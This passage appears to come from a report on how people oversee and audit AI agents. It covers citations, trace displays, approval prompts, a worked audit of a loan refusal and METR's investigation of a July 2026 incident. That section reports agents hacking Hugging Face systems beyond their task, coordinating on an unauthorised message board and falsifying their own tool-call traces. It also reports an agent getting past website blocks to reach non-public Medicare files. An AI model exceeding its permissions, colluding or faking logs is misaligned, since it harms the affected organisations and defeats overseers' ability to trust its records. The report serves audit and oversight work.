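Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Contradictions made participants less likely to accept a wrong answer, but participants still agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the other wrong answers that had explanations. The refusal letter in the loan case has no contradiction that would alert a reader if €3,200 were the wrong income.

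### Citations that few people open

Sources only help people catch a mistake if they read them, and in the same experiment 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly be due to more careful people clicking more often. Most of those who clicked still got the answer wrong, even though the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant. Agents' own citations are often worse than these, as the tests of citation support showed.

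Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured trust rather than reliance. In their study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. One group saw no citations, another saw one per answer, and a third saw five. Software searched for the cited pages after the chatbot had answered. Some participants instead saw random citations taken from other people's questions.

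Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant.

Ding and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that even random citations increased trust. In their analysis, having a citation added 0.39 points and the citation being random subtracted 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.12 over no citation. They compared random citations directly with none only for answers that participants had checked. Among those, answers with random citations scored slightly lower (7.55 against 7.73), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

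Participants could check a citation by moving the mouse over it to see the web address. They did so for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Those answers got lower trust ratings, but the experiment can't show whether checking reduced trust or people checked answers they already doubted. Checking a random citation had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot's next answers.

Together, the two experiments suggest that most of a citation's effect on trust comes from its presence alone. The words "Credit Policy, clause 4.2" probably make the refusal seem better justified to an applicant who cannot open the policy.

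### What people miss in a trace

There is much less evidence on traces. The experiments are recent and small, and they mostly test displays that the researchers built themselves.

The most detailed paper is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). It describes three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

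In one task of the first study, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. In another task, the log recorded three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the log.

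The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements, with the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each display was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

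People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The run behind the loan refusal would look reasonable too, because a flowchart would probably show that the agent looked up the income but not that it asked only for August.

In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

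| | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught just over half of the wrong answers with either display. Correct verdicts rose slightly because participants rejected two fewer right answers. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but with so few participants this may be chance. Those who accepted a wrong answer were clearly more confident in it with the checklist.

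Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green tick next to each completed requirement contributed to this false confidence. They had added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. A summary of a trace will often repeat the trace's errors and make them more convincing.

Other studies are more encouraging about speed. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 runs of web agents by hand. An average run had about 12 steps, but only 3 contained evidence for the final answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their tool picks out the pages with evidence and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and search terms. In a test with 14 people, it reduced time and perceived effort on the tasks they completed correctly. This result doesn't show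 whether it also did so on tasks they got wrong. The tool also missed about 14% of the relevant pages.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) turned the logs of programming agents into an interactive diagram. They report that people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with the diagram than with ordinary logs. Developers they interviewed beforehand distrusted the agents' own summaries and wanted to see recorded actions. Participants in the DiscoveryAgent experiment also found more errors with a trace, but an audit agent helped them.

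A better display can probably save reviewers time, but there is little evidence yet that it makes ordinary users much better at recognising wrong answers.

### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, send a message or change a file. Each prompt is a very short review, and people may see hundreds of them in a session.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because people may be approving out of habit or fatigue. A lender would make this mistake if its supervisors approved 500 of an agent's loan refusals in a row and it took that as proof that they no longer needed to check them.

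*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on a mode that approves every action automatically. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

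*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it examined rely heavily on asking the user for permission, and that often the only alternative is to let another language model decide. Neither option gives users much control, because frequent prompts encourage them to ignore warnings or grant too many permissions, and they may have little say over how the model decides.

These findings make it plausible that approval becomes automatic, but they come from people's own accounts and reports of failures. They don't measure how often people approve a harmful action at the first prompt compared with the hundredth. If a lender's staff approve decisions without looking at the file, their approval may not count as human involvement under the GDPR.

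A prompt should at least describe the effect of an action. A supervisor can learn almost nothing from "Run `send_letter`", but has a reason to stop on reading "Send a refusal to applicant A-2071; you cannot recall it". The lender should also prompt less often, and only for actions that are hard to undo.

### What it costs to check

The cost of checking explains much of this behaviour. Let r be the time it takes to do a task from scratch, v the time it takes to check the agent's work, and p the probability that the work is wrong. Someone who checks every output and redoes the wrong ones needs v + pr on average. This is faster than doing everything from scratch if

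v + pr < r

or, rearranged,

v < (1 − p)r

Suppose a supervisor needs 15 minutes to collect an applicant's payslips and debts and work out the ratio, and the agent is wrong in 20% of cases. Redoing those cases adds an average of 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes per case, so checking the agent's work saves time only if it takes less than 12 minutes. If every figure in the draft links to the line it came from, checking might take 3 minutes, for an average total of 6. If the supervisor has to search the whole trace, checking might take 14 minutes, for an average total of 17, and doing the work without the agent would be faster.

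In practice, the reviewer would more likely approve the refusal without reading it, since that takes a few seconds and the applicant bears most of the loss if it's wrong. A reviewer who considers only their own workload will check when checking takes less effort than the trouble they expect from a missed error. The lender can make checking easier or make missed errors matter more to the reviewer.

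The experiments fit this account. Kim and colleagues paid participants the same amount regardless of their answers. Most participants never opened a source, and those who did spent 2.1 minutes on a question instead of 1.1. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, only 2% of people given law questions reported using the explanations to check the AI, a smaller share than among those given reviews. The researchers suggest that checking an argument about a hard question takes more effort than glancing at highlighted words.

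An explanation makes checking easier only if it gives the reviewer something to compare. For example, a reviewer can check "Income €3,200, payslip of August, line 12" by reading one line of the payslip, whereas "Your debt payments are too high" leaves them to do the whole check themselves.

An easy check can also distract people from a more important one. The participants who reviewed Magentic-UI's work often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed mistakes elsewhere. In the refusal letter, the division is correct and is the easiest thing to check, so a supervisor who confirms it may feel they have reviewed the case.

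### Is it better to show more?

People have good reason to want to see more than a summary, which can leave out the step that went wrong. A reviewer who never sees the tool call, for example, can't notice that it covers only one month. Several participants felt lost when a summary separated the result from the process. They ranked the full Magentic-UI trace first among the displays for supporting checking, although they liked using it least.

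If Theta had been right 80% of the time instead of 50%, and people had agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, showing both sources and an explanation would have produced the most correct answers. People would have answered 69% of questions correctly with both, compared with 66% with an explanation alone, 65% with sources alone and 58% with a bare answer. Someone who mainly wants to prevent overreliance would still show the sources alone, because adding an explanation made people accept more wrong answers.

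The argument against showing more is that people don't read most of it but may still be reassured by the parts they skip. People trusted answers with five citations about as much as answers with one. The trace with a checklist gave people more to look at and made them more confident in their wrong judgments.

For a lender, missed errors matter more than a few extra minutes of a caseworker's time, so the case against showing much on the supervisor's screen is stronger than the case for it. The screen should show very little at first, but the supervisor should be able to open any part of the logged run.

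### A layered display for the loan

The first layer should fit on one screen and include whatever is missing or doubtful. If the lender's policy requires an average of three months' income, the supervisor might see this:

The proposed decision is to refuse, because the debt ratio is 43.75% and the limit in clause 4.2 is 40%. The ratio is based on existing payments of €1,150, a new payment of €250 and an income of €3,200. The income figure covers only August, but the policy requires three months.

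The warning in the second line is the most useful part. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked seeing the agent's assumptions and wanted to know what it had looked for and not found. But an agent won't list assumptions it fails to detect, so where possible an ordinary program should produce the warning by comparing the logged tool calls with the policy. The screen also shouldn't show a green tick for anything that only the agent has confirmed.

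Clicking a figure should open the evidence next to it. For the income, this is the relevant line of the payslip, and for the limit it's clause 4.2 with enough surrounding text to show any exceptions. A link to the first page of a 60-page policy isn't enough, because the supervisor then has to do most of the work of checking again. The complete trace comes last, for cases where the evidence doesn't settle the question.

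When sources disagree, such as a payslip and a bank statement that give different incomes, the supervisor should see both figures straight away, not just the one the agent chose. The lender could also show the best argument for approval when a case is close. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate, since people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

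They also point out that people who see the AI's answer first may anchor on it. The lender could hide the proposed decision until the supervisor has entered their own. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for close cases and a random sample of the others.

None of these choices guarantees that supervisors will catch more errors, so the lender has to measure whether they do. It can mix drafts containing known mistakes, such as a refusal based on a single month, with real ones, and stop the faulty drafts before they reach an applicant. It should then compare supervisors' approval rates for faulty and sound drafts before and after a change to the display. If both rates rise together, the new display has only made supervisors more willing to approve the agent's drafts.

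## Auditing one decision with all three records

A supervisor has a few minutes for each draft refusal, but an auditor who examines a refusal after a complaint has time to compare the explanation, the citation and the trace. In the loan case, each record looks fine by itself, and the error appears only when the auditor compares them.

### The procedure

An auditor can work through seven steps:

1. Fix what is under review: the decision, its date, the trace, and the versions of the model, the agent's instructions and the lender's policy that applied that day. Stop any scheduled deletion of these records.
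2. List every claim the decision rests on, including claims that nobody wrote down.
3. Link each claim to a source and to the tool call that fetched it.
4. Redo every calculation with figures from the sources, not from the letter.
5. Test whether the explanation is true of the decision by changing inputs and rerunning the agent.
6. Check who authorised each action that had consequences, and when.
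7. Write down the finding, the evidence, what remains unknown, and the remedy.

This order puts quick checks before slow ones. Redoing a division takes a minute, while testing an explanation can take a hundred runs. The auditor should also list the claims before reading the trace closely, because a long series of successful steps makes almost any result look reasonable.

### Solving the loan case

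Earlier examples tried out several possible faults, such as a policy that requires three months of income. The auditor now opens the Credit Policy that was in force on 14 September 2026, the day of the refusal:

> 4.2 Total monthly debt payments, including the new loan, must not exceed 40% of the applicant's gross monthly income.

There is no three-month rule, but the limit applies to gross income, before tax and other deductions. The full record of the income call includes an argument omitted from the simplified span shown earlier, `"basis": "net"`, which means the agent requested income after deductions. The applicant's August payslip shows €3,200 net and €4,000 gross.

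| Claim | Source | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing payments are €1,150 | Credit register | Debt lookup | Correct |
| The new loan costs €250 a month | Application form | Form lookup | Correct |
| Monthly income is €3,200 | August payslip | Income lookup, net | Correct for net income |
| Payments are 43.75% of income | The three figures above | Calculator | Correct for net income |
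| The limit is 40% | Clause 4.2 | None; the agent's instructions contained the figure | Correct |
| The limit applies to this ratio (unstated) | Clause 4.2 | None | Wrong, because the clause uses gross income |

With gross income, the ratio is €1,400 / €4,000 = 35%. The clause allows payments of up to €1,600, so the loan passes with €200 to spare.

The auditor then tests the explanation by rerunning the application. The agent refuses the unchanged application in all 20 reruns, and approves it in all 20 when the auditor replaces the €3,200 with €4,000. Changing the postcode makes no difference. As far as these tests can show, the explanation is faithful, because the agent did refuse over a ratio above 40%. But the refusal broke the lender's own policy, and an auditor who tested only faithfulness would have missed that.

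The trace also records that a supervisor approved the letter before it went out, so the agent had permission to send it. But the supervisor approved the draft after 19 seconds without opening the payslip or the clause, so the lender would struggle to show meaningful human involvement under the GDPR.

The auditor can now write the finding:

> The agent refused application A-2071 because it calculated a debt ratio of 43.75% from net income. Clause 4.2 requires gross income, which gives 35%, so the application met the limit. The letter reports the agent's calculation correctly but misapplies the clause. The lender's instructions to the agent summarised the clause as "40% of monthly income" and left out the word "gross". The log matches the hash held outside the lender. We have not yet checked how many other applicants this affected.

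The lender should withdraw the refusal, decide the application again and tell the applicant what went wrong. It should also correct the instructions and have the income tool reject requests for net income in loan decisions.

The lender then has to find other applicants affected by the same error. Someone who takes home 80% of their gross pay, as this applicant does, can have payments of up to 50% of net income and still pass clause 4.2. The agent would have wrongly refused everyone with that take-home rate whose payments were between 40% and 50% of net income. The lender can find them by searching its traces for `"basis": "net"` and recalculating each ratio using gross income.

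### What fewer records would have shown

| Records available | What a reviewer would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The arithmetic is right, so the refusal is correct |
| Citation, with the clause open | The lender limits payments to 40% of gross income; nothing follows about this applicant |
| Trace | The agent fetched the figures, calculated correctly and had approval |
| Explanation and citation | The clause specifies gross income and the letter only "income", which is worth a question but proves nothing |
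| Explanation and trace | The letter matches the run, so the refusal is correct and well documented |
| Citation and trace | The agent requested net income where the clause requires gross, so the ratio is wrong |

The explanation and the trace are the most misleading pair to compare. They agree because the letter repeats a figure from the run, so their agreement adds no evidence that the agent used the right kind of income.

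The auditor can find the error using only the citation and the trace. The explanation shows what the lender told the applicant and therefore has to correct, but a trace that includes the text of the letter shows this too. None of the three records contains the €4,000, so the auditor has to get it from the payslip.

The applicant is in a better position than an outside reviewer because they have their own payslip. With the letter and the text of clause 4.2, they could have found the error without seeing the trace. The lender could have made this possible by printing the clause in the letter and writing "net income" instead of "income".

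### Claim-to-evidence graphs

Linking claims to evidence by hand is manageable for six claims but not for a run that edits files and runs code for hours. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that builds a graph of these links in three layers. The tool works alongside an unmodified agent, in this case OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

The lowest layer consists of Trace Records. An ordinary program copies the session transcript and sorts its entries into types such as messages, tool calls and results. It also lists entries it doesn't recognise, so that gaps stay visible.

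A language model then groups these records into Evidence Nodes. One node might hold a command and its output, and another a file or plot that a reviewer can open. The model groups the Evidence Nodes into Workflow Nodes, which represent phases such as inspecting data, doing the work, validating it and making a claim.

The model also has labelled links between nodes. A step *uses* a file or *produces* one, a result is *checked_by* a test, and evidence *supports* a claim. Two more labels, *frames* and *informs*, link requirements and findings to the later work they shape. A reviewer starts from the final claim and follows the links back to the original records.

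Kim, Miao and Liu demonstrated the tool on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data, and the graph linked the reported daily pattern through a plot and tables to a script that had failed, its repair and the successful rerun. In the other, the agent added a function to a Python library. Its closing message reported one passing test run, but the graph separated an early test of the basic behaviour from a later one that covered missing inputs, so a reviewer could see how much each test supported.

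These examples show that the graphs can be useful, but not how often their links are right or whether reviewers find more errors by using them. Kim, Miao and Liu acknowledge that the model's grouping and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They propose building the graph repeatedly from the same session to see whether it changes.

In the loan case, the model might well draw a *supports* link from clause 4.2 to the refusal, since both mention a 40% limit. A reviewer who accepted the link without reading the clause would miss the word "gross", and therefore the error. The tool also logs how it built the graph, which helps a reviewer tell the agent's mistakes from mistakes in the graph.

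### The Minimal Explanation Packet

An auditor would have less to reconstruct if the lender had collected the evidence when the agent made the decision. Raza and colleagues propose a standard record for this, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains:

- a summary of the agent's plan, with the alternatives it rejected
- identifiers and hashes of the sources it retrieved
- its tool calls, with inputs, outputs and errors
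- any safety or policy rules it triggered, and measured differences between groups of people
- signatures and timestamps
- an estimate of the computing resources and energy used, where available

Before the decision goes out, a program checks that the packet has a signature and matches the trace. It also checks that the agent followed its plan closely enough and that the difference between groups is below a set limit. If any check fails, the program holds the decision and alerts a person.

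Raza and colleagues also suggest a score for citations. If D_cite is the set of documents the output cites and D_ret the set the agent retrieved, the score is

A = |D_cite ∩ D_ret| / max(1, |D_cite|)

The refusal letter cites one document, the Credit Policy, which the agent never opened. Its score, the share of cited documents that the agent opened, is 0/1 = 0. That would be a useful warning, because it might prompt someone to read the clause. But if the agent had opened the clause and overlooked the word "gross", the score would have been 1 and the decision just as wrong.

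The four checks before release do not include this score, and they would probably have let the refusal through. The agent planned to fetch the income and compare the ratio with 40%, and it did. The lender can't check for differences between groups using the trace of a single decision, because calculating those differences requires many decisions.

The packet design is still untested, but it is a good list of what to save. For loan decisions, a lender should add the policy version and a definition of every figure, including whether income is gross or net.

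### METR's reconstruction of the July incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their evidence in unusual detail.

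| Record | Amount | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission | 1.2 million, which the researchers pieced together into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files | Agents also communicated through other channels |
| Transcripts with the agents' actions and full reasoning text | About 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long | Many lack short stretches; none has times for individual actions |
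| Conversations with OpenAI researchers | Nine people | OpenAI's own investigation was still under way |

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. On an earlier visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, they could trace 3 of the 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, found that those transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and supplied a much larger set.

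With the larger set, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and attributed six more to an agent in the set. They concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 is slightly too small to establish that, since the true share could be about 95%, but the set was clearly close to complete.

To put events in order, they looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They estimated the times of the actions between those moments and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

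They could then establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. They could also trace which agents wrote and read particular messages. Many agents had noted in their reasoning text that the attack was outside their task.

#### When the agent falsifies the trace

Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. Some had altered the software that executes their commands, so a transcript could show one command while another ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

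This weakens the assumption that a trace is reliable because the harness writes it. A hash chain doesn't help, since it protects an entry only after the software has logged it. For important decisions, an auditor should compare the agent's trace with a log that the agent can't access, such as the payroll database's record of the requests it received.

#### What stayed uncertain

The researchers never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at almost the same moment early on 12 July. They also had only weak evidence of the agents' motives. A model labelled the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack and classified 97 of the agents as wanting information about how an automated program would score their task. These labels are based on reasoning text, which may be inaccurate, and the researchers had no time to check the labels closely.

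There was so much material that METR had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

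### Records that nobody read in time

OpenAI had records of the Hugging Face attack, but unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI noticed the activity only well after others had contained it.

A slower case began on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around blocks on an Australian Medicare statistics website and reached non-public files. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI learned of this during a review in August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took another five days to inform the national cybersecurity centre. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

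OpenAI presumably had some record of the run, since a review in August could uncover what had happened in June. But that record gave no protection for weeks, and a better log would not have helped unless someone had read it sooner or a program had raised an alarm when the agent was repeatedly blocked.

A lender should therefore decide who reads its traces, how soon, and whom that person tells about a problem. In the loan case, the automatic warning suggested for the supervisor's screen could have caught the net income on the first day, but only if its programmer had read clause 4.2 carefully.

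### What blocks an audit

#### Runs that do not repeat

Replaying the refusal with the recorded tool results keeps the data fixed, but the model's decision may still change. Getting 20 refusals in 20 replays doesn't rule out a true refusal rate as low as 86%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the agent makes a new tool call during a replay, such as one for a bank statement, there is no recorded result to return.

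Replaying the July incident would have been far harder because the agents were reacting to one another and to outside systems. The researchers relied on the records instead. Auditors should generally prefer evidence that doesn't depend on a rerun. In the loan case, for example, the 35% ratio follows from a payslip and a clause, even if the agent acts differently when rerun.

#### Retired models

The researchers could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the July incident. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not access it either. This was a sensible precaution for a model that had taken part in an attack, but it prevented any test of the model's explanations.

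A lender can also lose access to a model simply because the provider replaces it with a newer one. The auditor can then complete every step except testing the explanation. A lender that expects disputes should test a sample of explanations soon after the decisions, while the model is still available, and keep the results.

#### Records in several hands

An auditor working for the lender can ask the model provider, or whoever runs the income database, for their records but can't demand them. This limit matters in the Medicare case, where the Australian agency has stated that the agent wrote files to an internal server. Investigators are still examining that claim. OpenAI's trace and the server's log are both relevant to it, but they belong to different organisations.

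#### Auditors who depend on the company

OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine and agreed seven questions with them. Its safeguards and its own investigation were out of scope. It could remove any non-public information from the text, and limited direct quotations from reasoning text to thirty. METR took no payment, but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions. According to the published statement on redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions apart from what the text notes.

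A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter called for editorial independence, the kind of access that the US transport accident investigator has, and laws requiring companies to grant access after serious incidents.

The criticism of the terms is fair because the questions most useful for preventing another incident were out of scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

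Even so, a dependent auditor has some leverage. The researchers got the larger set of transcripts after measuring how much was missing from the first one. An auditor at the lender can do the same by picking refusal letters at random from the outgoing mail and asking for the trace of each. If the lender can produce only 60 of 100, the auditor can estimate that about 40% of the traces are missing, and can report that figure even if the lender refuses to explain it.
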